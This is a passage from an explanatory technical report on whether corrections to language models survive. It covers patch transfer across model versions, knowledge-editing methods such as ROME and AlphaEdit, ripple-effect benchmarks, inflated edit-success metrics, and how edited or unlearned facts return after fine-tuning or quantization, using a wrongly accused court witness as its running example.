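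If a transfer works badly and the engineers still have their examples, they can add the old difference and then repeat some of the training. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the last OLMo copy after adding the earliest difference, its score rose from 19.6% to 78.6%, above the 75.5% from direct fine-tuning. In several cases the combined method also needed fewer training steps.

To save money, engineers often patch a model by training a small add-on module and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) notes that such a module performs significantly worse if engineers attach it unchanged to an updated model. It proposes Trans-PEFT, a way to train the module on the old model so that it will also work on the new one. In tests with 7 base models and 12 datasets, modules trained this way kept their performance after the update, with gains of up to 30%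 over ordinary modules moved across unchanged. But a team has to choose this method when it makes the patch, possibly long before it knows about the update.

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a way to transfer an existing patch to a new model. Two models can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so a change copied weight by weight can end up in the wrong places. The method matches up the two models before transferring the change, and needs no retraining or extra data. The paper still advises developers to keep checking the updated models for errors and biases.

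These experiments mostly measured broad skills, such as mathematics or Turkish, so they don't show whether a correction about a single surveyor would survive the same transfer. Copying a difference also requires the weights of both versions, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have. Such a company can instead keep its examples and train the new version on them, if the provider offers fine-tuning for that version.

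Before doing either, a team should test the new version without the patch. Lin and colleagues also trained Llama 3.0 on Sinhala, which raised its score from 23.3% to 29.0%. Llama 3.1 scored 33.0% without that training, and adding the old difference lowered its score to 32.3%. If the news site's new model already answers the stored questions about Farrant correctly, the old patch can only add risk.

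## Does correcting one fact in the weights correct what follows from it?

A knowledge edit changes one fact in the weights and is meant to disturb the rest of the model less than a fine-tuning patch does. But the model's answers about whatever follows from that fact have to change too. For example, if Odile Farrant was a witness at the trial, she was not the defendant and no court sentenced her.

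### Where the methods put a new fact

Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Odile Farrant, role in the trial, defendant). An edit changes the object, here from "defendant" to "witness".

Locate-then-edit methods change the model's weights where researchers believe it stores facts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part copies information between words, and a feed-forward part then processes each word separately. ROME changes one matrix in the feed-forward part of a single layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT and restricts the change so that it barely affects a sample of facts that should stay the same.

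MEND edits a model's weights using a second network, trained beforehand on many practice edits. An ordinary training step on the corrected answer would change the fact and much else, so the second network turns that step into a narrower one.

External memories keep the original weights and store corrections beside them. SERAC has a list of corrections and a classifier that decides whether a question concerns one of them. If so, a small second model answers. GRACE stores vectors for one layer and substitutes a saved output when the model's vector at that layer is close enough to a stored one. WISE keeps an edited copy of part of a layer and chooses between the copy and the original for each question. All three share a weakness with filters, because the old fact is still in the original weights and the correction works only when the system detects that a question calls for it.

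### ROME's update, worked through

When the model has read the last piece of a subject's name, the feed-forward part produces a vector called a key, which represents the subject. A matrix then multiplies the key to give a second vector, the value, which carries information about the subject to later layers. ROME changes the matrix so that the same key gives a different value. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, set out the update as

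W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

- W is the matrix before the edit and W′ the matrix after it.
- k is the subject's key.
- v is the new value. The algorithm finds it by adjusting a trial vector until the model is likely to give the new answer.
- C describes which directions are common among keys. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
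- Λ is the difference between the new value and the current one, scaled so that W′k comes out as exactly v.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

Take a layer with only two dimensions, and let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k is (1, 0), the divisor is 1, and Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Writing each matrix row by row,

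W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The edited key now gives (0, 1), as intended. The effect on any other key q follows from the same formula:

change in output = Λ × (C⁻¹k · q).

The key (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so its output stays the same. The key (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8, so its output moves by 0.8 × (−1, 1), from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4).

If the engineers want to protect that third key, they can choose a different row for the update, at right angles to (0.8, 0.6). AlphaEdit does roughly this for its sample of facts. The last column below shows the result.

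| Key | Output before | After ROME's edit | After an edit that protects (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) |
| (0.8, 0.6), large overlap | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The protected key keeps its output, but the output of the key that ROME did not affect now changes. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which makes this much easier for an algorithm to avoid.

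The formula doesn't represent what one fact implies about another. What changes in the edited layer depends on how much the keys overlap. The other Farrant in the next town shares Odile Farrant's surname and probably has a similar key, so the edit could make the model call him a trial witness. A question about who stood in the dock has the trial as its subject, and its key may hardly overlap with hers, so the model could still name her. He et al. cite earlier work in which ROME's edits often failed to carry over when someone asked about the fact in the reverse direction.

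Measurements on real models support this explanation. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, split each key into a part that varies between subjects and a part that many subjects share. The shared part accounted for 68% of the effect of MEMIT's edits, and 81% of the effect of AlphaEdit's, on questions about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed. Their method, SUIT, removes the shared part from the key before computing the update and narrows the new value. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, 74% of the neighbouring facts tested were still correct with SUIT, compared with 31% with AlphaEdit and 28% with MEMIT.

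Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found a matching pattern with five methods on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Facts that should have stayed the same went wrong more often the closer their keys were to the edited fact's key. This is only a correlation. SUIT's improvement is better evidence of a cause because it came from changing the keys and values.

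### Ripple effects

Overlap determines the edited layer's output, but later layers could still draw the right conclusions from the new value. Researchers test this by asking the model about facts that depend on the edit. The changes that one edit should cause elsewhere are its ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test collection for measuring them. It has six criteria, which the paper illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

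| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule change too | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The model can go on from the new object to a further fact | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The model can reach the edited fact from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
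| Subject aliasing | The edit applies to the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson is Carminowe's brother |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject remain | Prince's mother is the same |

The collection contains 2,000 edits based on recent additions to the public database Wikidata, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on popular subjects. These add up to 4,000, but the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions whose supporting facts the model could already recall, so missing knowledge of those facts doesn't explain the failures.

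ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. They did well on aliases, but on GPT-2 ROME scored only 27% for logical generalization and 38% for each kind of compositionality. It also scored 38% on relation specificity, so an edit to one fact about a subject often damaged others. Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. On GPT-J, ROME's logical generalization was 54% for random subjects and 6% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more facts that depend on the edit. Farrant is obscure, so an edit about her might be more consistent.

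In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA 7B, the model gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. It said something like "unknown" 45% of the time and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. For someone in Farrant's position, "unknown" would be an acceptable failure, but a new false claim about her might not be.

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact before the question, introduced by the words "Imagine that". This in-context editing scored more than 10 percentage points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 29 points higher on LLaMA. With in-context editing, GPT-3's average scores on the three sets of edits ranged from 78% to 90%, but on two of the sets it got only about a third of the logical-generalization questions right, often because it declined to answer. The result favours putting a correction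 in the system prompt over editing the weights, but the prompts tested contained only one correction and no other instructions that could interfere with it.

RippleEdits dates from 2023, and newer methods have improved on some criteria. Park and colleagues ran 100 edits on popular subjects:

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Compositionality I | 26% | 48% | 50% |
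| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 22% | 60% | 50% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT handle aliases and keep other correct answers, but they get only about a quarter of the logical consequences right. The small differences between them mean little with 100 edits. The row of zeros also needs caution, because Cohen and colleagues measured 21% for MEMIT on the same criterion, using popular subjects and a much weaker model, GPT-2. Different set-ups may explain part of the gap. Still, low scores on this criterion are to be expected, given how models answer questions in two steps.

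### Why two-step questions fail

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for the world's tallest building to the Eiffel Tower. If the model has taken in the change, it should also place the world's tallest building in France. To do so, it must identify the building and then its country, and in these tests it must do this without writing down the first step.

He and colleagues used ROME to edit facts in GPT-J at different layers. They then asked the model 240 questions in which the edited fact was the first step and 359 in which it was the second. They used another 100 edits to measure specificity, the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the true answer.

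| Edited layers | Correct when the edit is step one | Correct when the edit is step two | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The model finds the intermediate answer in its earlier layers and uses it in later ones. If a new fact about the Burj Khalifa is stored at layer 5, the model can't use it to answer a question that mentions only "the tallest building in the world", because it has already passed layer 5 by the time it works out which building that is. Researchers call this failure "hopping too late". It would also explain low scores on Compositionality II, where the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never contains the word "Prince".

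Editing a later layer causes a different problem, because a reworded question is less likely to trigger the edit. The keys for the original wording and a rewording are less alike at later layers, with an average similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25. When the edited fact was the first step, the model correctly answered a direct, reworded question about it 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5, but 31.7% of the time after an edit at layer 20.

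He and colleagues also found that the model can give the edited fact instead of the final answer, for example by naming the Eiffel Tower when the question was about a country. After an edit at layer 5, this blocked about 30% of the final answers the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 3% before any edit.

Their remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers so that one copy is likely to be in the right place. With six layers, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but all of the gain came from questions where the edit was the second step. Specificity fell sharply, and the model's text became much more repetitive. An operator would be unlikely to accept these side effects to correct a single fact.

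*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) traces the problem to the form in which training stores a fact. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on new facts, which they then recalled 97–100% of the time. On 213 questions where the new fact was the first step in a chain, the models were right about 30% of the time, compared with 51–54% on the same chains with their original facts.

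The models can reason with a fact they have just learned when the second step of the question receives the right input. Shi tested this by intervening partway through a question. If the model had learned that someone was now a citizen of Japan, Shi replaced the internal vector for "her country of citizenship" with the vector the same model produces when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on how the model had learned the fact, to 54–55%. Substituting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% on any of the models. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan" without making the phrase "her country of citizenship" represent Japan internally.

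Shi then added a term to the training that pulls the two vectors together. This raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 62–71%, better than the models did with their own knowledge. But the models kept only 46–66% of the facts they had known about other subjects of the same kind, such as other people's citizenship, so the fix wasn't targeted. After plain fine-tuning, they had kept even fewer, 26–42%.

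Shi and He both kept the models from writing out their reasoning. Many current assistants write intermediate steps before they answer, and a model that has written "The tallest building is the Eiffel Tower" can use that sentence to find the country. These assistants may therefore do better on two-step questions than the scores suggest. Writing out the steps would not help if the edit did not change the fact a question depends on, such as the name of the defendant.

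### Writing the consequences as well

Engineers can write a fact's consequences into the weights together with the fact, rather than relying on the model to infer them. Huang and colleagues do this with a method called Joint Neighborhood Optimization. For each edit, the method uses logical rules and a language model to list the facts that should change, and it also collects facts that should stay the same. It then plans the new values for the whole group together. Facts with similar keys get values that one change to the matrix can produce, and large changes near the protected facts are penalised. If the planned values would not lead to the intended answers, the method rejects the edit.

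They tested the method on 839 edits on popular subjects from RippleEdits, with models of 1.5, 6 and 8 billion weights. The paper reports gains of at least 7.0% on every measure of ripple effects, relative to the best rival on that measure. On Llama 3 8B, logical generalization rose from 63.1% to 72.1%, and the score for preserving unrelated facts about the subject rose from 58.7% to 72.4%. But the edits themselves succeeded slightly less often, 96.2% of the time against 99.2% for the best rival, partly because the method rejected 3.7% of them.

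The rival methods also received the lists of related facts, so the planning seems to help. The lists probably explain why every method scored so much higher here than in Park and colleagues' test, where AlphaEdit's logical generalization was 21% rather than 60.5%. But a person or program has to draw the conclusions first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee correct answers about facts outside it, and suggest holding back more implied facts for testing. For Farrant, the engineers could write "witness", "no conviction" and "no sentence" into the weights together, but they would still miss any accusation they hadn't thought of.

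### How the usual tests inflated success

The reported success rates for the edits themselves can also mislead. Papers on editing commonly report that more than 90% of edits succeed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what that means for users. They took 19,249 questions from three standard collections, found the 12,715 that Llama 2 7B answered wrongly, and edited in the right answers, starting each time from the original model. They then scored the results using both the usual tests from editing research and the ordinary standards for question answering.

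| Method | Customary test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average fell from about 96% to 38.5%. GRACE lowers that average considerably; the other five methods average 46%. Even the best method, a form of fine-tuning, left almost four in ten errors uncorrected.

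Much of the inflation came from giving the model parts of the correct answer during the test. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model would begin with "Albert". In the customary test, the researchers mark the first word wrong, then supply "Wilhelm" and check whether the model continues with "Conrad". They then supply "Conrad" and check for "Röntgen". If the model gets both right, it scores two words out of three, although a user would have seen the wrong name. This procedure, called teacher forcing, is useful in training, but nobody can supply the right words to a deployed assistant. On 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B and an ordinary instruction in the prompt, having the model continue from its own words cut WISE's score from 84% to 59% and ROME's from 93% to 85%.

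The usual test also cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let answers end naturally and had another model judge them, ROME's score fell from 78% to 56% and WISE's from 48% to 11%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then added something that made it wrong, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the correct name over and over, which a reader would find odd but not misleading. These lower scores therefore probably count some harmless failures along with real ones, such as a false statement after the right answer.

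An operator with many complaints needs to edit the same model many times. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits, one after another, to three models. In the realistic test, only 9.3% of the corrections held on average, and the average was that high only because fine-tuning kept 40.5%. The other methods kept about 3%. But the fine-tuned models retained only 0.4% to 20% of the unrelated facts in the test. Another method, GRACE, preserved every unrelated fact but made only about 2% of the corrections.

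Park and colleagues report much better results for methods that Yang and colleagues did not include. After 1,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer for 96.5% of the facts with AlphaEdit and 99.6% with SUIT. On this collection, they gave no credit for partly correct answers, so teacher forcing could not inflate the scores, but they still ignored whatever the model wrote after the answer. The side effects grew with the number of edits. After 5,000 edits in batches of 100, the model edited with SUIT still gave 95.8% of the new answers, but only 19.5% of neighbouring facts remained correct, down from 74% after 1,000 edits. The newer methods seem to have postponed the collapse, and a news site with a dozen corrections might never reach it.

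### How the old answer comes back

An edited model can also answer a direct question with the new fact, yet return to the old one when the conversation contains certain other text. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They tested seven editing methods on models of up to 14 billion weights, using three kinds of context before the question that all mentioned the old answer.

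With one kind of context, Llama 3 8B went back to the old answer in 72.5% of cases after edits with AlphaEdit and in 70.3% after edits with PMET, a related method. Without the context, every one of these AlphaEdit edits had passed the standard test. Larger models were no less likely to revert. Qwen2.5 14B did so in 72.6% of cases with AlphaEdit and 75.8% with PMET.

Xie and colleagues measured these failure rates only on cases in which a model had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so the rates don't apply to edits in general. Park and colleagues used a different collection, which also puts sentences about the old answer before the question, and the new fact held in 74% of cases with MEMIT, 89% with AlphaEdit and 92% with SUIT. Ordinary edits therefore hold much more often than the 70% figures suggest, though a correction that fails once in ten such conversations would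 not satisfy Farrant.

Xie and colleagues traced the reversal to two places in the model. In the earlier layers, the added context weakens the build-up of the new answer at the subject's name. In the later layers, a few attention heads, small units that copy information between words, copy the old answer to the position where the model predicts its next word. ROME and similar methods change feed-forward matrices in earlier layers, so they leave these heads unchanged.

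To check whether the heads cause the reversal, the researchers switched them off. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, this lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36% and raised that of the new one from 16% to 21%. The heads clearly contribute, but the old answer was still more likely than the new one without them, so something else must support it too. He and colleagues found that the old answer also persisted in GPT-J, where in 46% of cases it was still among the ten most likely next words after the edit. Both results suggest that these edits suppress the old fact with a stronger competitor rather than remove it.

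The contexts that bring back an old answer are common. A reader who has heard the rumour about Farrant will probably mention it in the question. The assistant's search may also return an article that quotes the accusation. Someone who tested the edit with a neutral question and search switched off would see neither problem.

### Small models and invented facts

The largest model whose weights these studies edited has 20 billion weights, and most have 6 to 8 billion. Today's leading assistants are far more capable, and edits could work better or worse on them. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME handled ripple effects better on larger models, between 345 million and 20 billion weights, while Xie and colleagues found that larger edited models were no better at resisting old answers.

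Most of the edits also replace a true fact with an invented one, such as moving a famous building to another country, so that researchers can be sure the new answer came from the edit. An invented fact contradicts much of what the model has learned, whereas a correction may agree with it, so the tests may be too pessimistic about ordinary corrections. If a model wrongly gives Frankfurt as the capital of Germany, for example, it has probably learned plenty about Berlin that fits the right answer. But Yang and colleagues' study used real questions and real mistakes, and its results were also poor. Correcting the model about Farrant could be like inserting an invented fact, since the model may have learned about her only from newspaper reports that put her name near "fraud".

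There is little public evidence that companies repair their assistants with knowledge edits. None of the companies in the incidents above mentioned one, though Google and Meta explained little about what they had changed. ROME and similar methods need access to the weights, so an operator that rents its model can't use them.

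## Do edits to the weights survive later training?

An operator that edits its own model will probably change the weights again, perhaps to teach the assistant a new task or make it cheaper to run. Researchers usually test an edit right after making it. Several groups have also tested edits after the next change to the weights, and found that many had stopped working. The number that stopped working varied greatly with the model, the editing method and the kind of training.

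### Before and after fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared 254 configurations. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND to edit GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, open models with up to 8 billion weights. Then they trained the edited models on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. Full fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, while LoRA and DoRA left them unchanged and trained a small add-on. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the change separately.

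The table shows success rates for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a collection of factual questions.

| Model and editing method | Before training | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 85.31% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 81.70% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 45.18% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 55.11% | 24.74% |
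| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 46.00% | 10.22% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 51.53% | 24.36% |

No kind of training left the edits intact in every model. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits to GPT-J but wiped out most of those to Llama 2. LoRA cut the success of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2 from 93.23% to 50.45%, even though it trains added weights and leaves the edited ones unchanged. Removing the added weights restores the edited model, so LoRA suppressed the edits rather than erasing them.

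Full fine-tuning slightly raised the success rate of MEMIT edits on GPT2-XL. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can block one another. An edit that changes one person's mother tongue to "Russian" may also make "English" less likely, so another edit meant to produce "English" fails. If fine-tuning erases the first edit, the second can start to work.

The paper's summaries understate the worst losses. The abstract gives the greatest decay as 25.27%, for AlphaEdit on GPT-J, but that figure comes from a table that covers only GPT-J. In the text, the fall from 93.23% to 50.45% is described as the largest, but full fine-tuning took the same edited model down to 24.36%. With 100 AlphaEdit edits, GPT2-XL fell from 97.18% to 18.04%.

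AlphaEdit usually lost more than MEMIT, though on Llama 2 it started so much higher that it still finished ahead in the table. Cheng and colleagues think AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile because it writes them in directions that its protected facts hardly use. If the training examples hardly use those directions either, training can overwrite the edits without making the model worse at the new task.

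That explanation is incomplete because it leaves out what would make training overwrite the edits. A training step changes a matrix along the directions its examples use, so an edit stored entirely outside those directions should stay as it was. The new examples may use the edit's directions more than the protected facts did. Or training may change earlier layers, so that Odile Farrant's name reaches the edited layer as a different key and no longer triggers the correction. The paper doesn't test either possibility.

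The subject of the training data seems to matter too. In five of the six comparisons that Cheng and colleagues list, edits did worse after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, than after training on the commonsense questions. In one of the five, the success rate was 75.56% after HotpotQA and 89.87% after the commonsense questions. In the sixth comparison, nearly all the edits worked after either kind of training. A news site would probably train its assistant on factual material, which may be the riskier kind.

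### How many working edits broke?

A success rate can hide edits that broke during fine-tuning, because other edits that had failed may start to succeed. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 edits and 900 succeed. Fine-tuning then breaks 180 of those 900 and makes 15 of the 100 failed edits succeed. The number of successful edits falls by 165, although 180 broke, and the edit flip ratio is 20% (180 of 900).

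flip ratio = 180 / 900 = 20%

success rate afterwards = (900 − 180 + 15) / 1,000 = 73.5%

relative drop in success = (90 − 73.5) / 90 = 18.3%

The success rate measures the share of corrections that work now, which helps the operator decide whether to release the model. The flip ratio estimates the risk that a correction that worked yesterday no longer works. If Farrant's correction is among the 180, the 15 other people's corrections that have started to work don't help her.

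The measure is useful, but the published values don't fit the paper's success rates. For example, after 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on another collection, CounterFact, the success rate was 99.10%, and the paper reports a flip ratio of 22.39% after LoRA. If that share of the successful edits had stopped working, the success rate would have fallen to 76.9%, and edits that had failed at first could have raised it by at most 0.9 points. Yet the reported drop was only 4.76 points. In another case, the paper gives a flip ratio of zero although success fell by 66 points. The two tables may define success differently, or some entries may be wrong. The 25.27% in the abstract comes from the same table of flip ratios, so it deserves the same caution.

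### Edited facts against facts from pretraining

Fine-tuning can damage anything a model knows, so these losses don't show that edits are unusually fragile. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared how well edited facts and facts learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning. They edited 50 facts that a model knew well to make them false, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. They left 100 other facts that the model had learned in pretraining unedited for comparison.

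They then gave GPT2-XL four kinds of further training:

- ordinary web text
- short factual statements in the same form as the edits
- film reviews to classify as positive or negative
- instructions and questions with model answers

They removed training text that shared keywords with the facts under test, so the training could not simply contradict an edit. They also stopped each kind of training at a fixed point, so that models edited in different ways received comparable amounts of training.

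About 80% of the pretraining facts survived in every case. Edited facts mostly did worse, and the results were similar on Llama 3 8B, which received only the question-and-answer training:

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Pretraining facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN, like MEND, uses a second network to compute the edit. All of its edits worked at first, but later training broke 18.5% of them. The pretraining facts ended at a similar level, but they had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when the researchers edited the model, and they stayed there during later training.

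A model's high confidence in an edit just after it was made did not predict that the edit would last. After editing with ROME, GPT2-XL gave the new answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts from pretraining, but it lost far more of the edits than of the pretraining facts during later training.

When an edit failed, the old answer usually did not return. After ROME's edit, GPT2-XL gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2% as the developer of Windows Mobile. After further training on web text, its top three answers were Intel, Nokia and Google, with neither Apple nor Microsoft among them. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a model that lost an edit from "Paris" to "Philadelphia" answered "London". In Farrant's case, a model that loses the correction that she was a witness might call her a juror or the judge. Neither study tested models with the old answer in the conversation,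 so the old accusation could still come back if a reader mentions it.

### Does freezing layers protect an edit?

Wen and Zhang think edits are fragile because the model stores them more narrowly than ordinary facts. ROME writes a fact into a single layer, whereas pretraining probably spreads it over many. They tested this by limiting which of GPT2-XL's 48 layers could change during later training. When the edit was in layer 1 and only the layers after 40 were trained, edited facts survived as well as pretraining facts. In another test, they trained only five neighbouring layers at a time. Edits held up worst when those five surrounded the edited layer, while pretraining facts held up about equally well whichever five were trained.

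This is good evidence that the location of an edit matters, but narrow storage can't be the only reason edits are lost. MEMIT spread its edits over six layers and kept fewer of them than ROME did, although it also made ten edits at once, which may have outweighed any benefit from spreading them. Wen and Zhang also mention that a model sees an ordinary fact in many wordings during pretraining, while an editing method usually gives it only one. ROME's edits lasted best when the later training used the same kind of short statement, which supports this explanation. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write one fact into a single layer using many wordings and see how long it lasts.

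Cheng and colleagues report the opposite result for freezing layers. They made 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, then trained it further. Edit success was 98% after training all the layers, 72% after training only the unedited ones and 66% after training only the edited ones. They suggest that when fewer layers are trained, each must change more for the model to learn the same amount.

But the 98% probably belongs to GPT2-XL. Both it and the figure for 1,000 edits, 90.55%, match the paper's results for that model after DoRA. The main results for Llama 2 are 61–66% with 100 edits and 52–57% with 1,000. Compared with those figures, training only the unedited layers preserved slightly more edits than training everything, which would agree with Wen and Zhang.

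Even if freezing the edited layers works, it leaves the model less room to learn the new task and makes training take longer. An operator who has made many edits across many layers may have no layers left to train.

### Forgotten text that comes back

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, shows more directly whether a change to the weights has removed anything.

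In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues took models that had apparently forgotten such data and compressed them by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Operators routinely do this to save memory. Before compression, models whose unlearning method tried to preserve their other abilities had kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. Compression to 4 bits per weight raised that figure to 83%, while compression to 8 bits hardly changed it.

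In one of their tests, models had to continue passages from the Harry Potter books. The scores measure how closely the continuations matched the real text, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning the books | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model and the retrained one look alike. Compression adds no information about Harry Potter, and it did not help the retrained model recite the books, so the unlearned model must still have contained most of the text.

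Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of unlearned material to rounding. Unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and compression can round these away. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits, the available values are 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning changed a weight from 5 to 9, compression erases the change by turning both values into 0. At this precision, a change of 4 survives only if it crosses a rounding boundary, which happens roughly 16% of the time. At 8 bits, the values are about 1.56 apart, so 5 becomes 4.7, 9 becomes 9.4, and most of the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) gives much the same explanation.

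Later studies show that 4-bit compression doesn't always bring back what a model has unlearned. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) concentrated the change in a LoRA add-on to make it large enough to survive rounding. But their ordinary unlearned models also showed little return at 4 bits, including one that used the same method as the model in the table. Some of them had forgotten little in the first place, so there was less to come back. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery with its own method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a small recovery, with the score for copying news articles rising from about 1 to 6, still well below the retrained model's 20. However, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that 4-bit compression generally weakens unlearning compared with 8-bit.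 The 83% is therefore typical of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, not of unlearning in general.

Unrelated training can also bring back unlearned material. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, measured how well a model could recite BBC articles. The score was 58.40 before unlearning and 2.53 after. They then trained the model on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the score returned to 57.27. The puzzles didn't contain the articles, so the model must have kept them through unlearning.

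How much forgotten knowledge returns depends on the model and the unlearning method. Wang and colleagues also made models forget hazardous biology knowledge. Before unlearning, a small model called Zephyr answered 36% of the test questions wrongly. One unlearning method raised this error rate to 68%, but it averaged 42% during six kinds of unrelated training, so most of the effect was gone. A different method raised Llama 3 8B's error rate from 28% to 73%, and it averaged 61% during later training. Wang and colleagues' own method, which prepares the model for later training, kept Zephyr's error rate at 65%. But when they retrained that model on just 60 of the forgotten examples, its error rate fell to 54%.

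The form of later training examples may matter more than their subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of invented authors, then trained it on questions about either the same authors' lives or the full names of different authors. Training on different authors' names brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. One possible reason is that the model had learned during unlearning to avoid answering "What is the full name of the author...?", then learned from the new examples to answer it again. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning made the names less likely to return. By the same logic, training the news site's assistant to answer "What was this person's role in the trial?" about other people might do more to bring back the accusation against Farrant than training it on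 articles about her.

In these cases, unlearning had suppressed the material rather than removed it. If the material does not return after rounding, it may still be only strongly suppressed, and some other kind of training could bring it back. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that forgotten items could still be fully restorable in models that had 0% accuracy on them. Even retrained models scored highly on its restoration test because they kept what they had learned in pretraining, so the test needs a comparison model that never saw the data.

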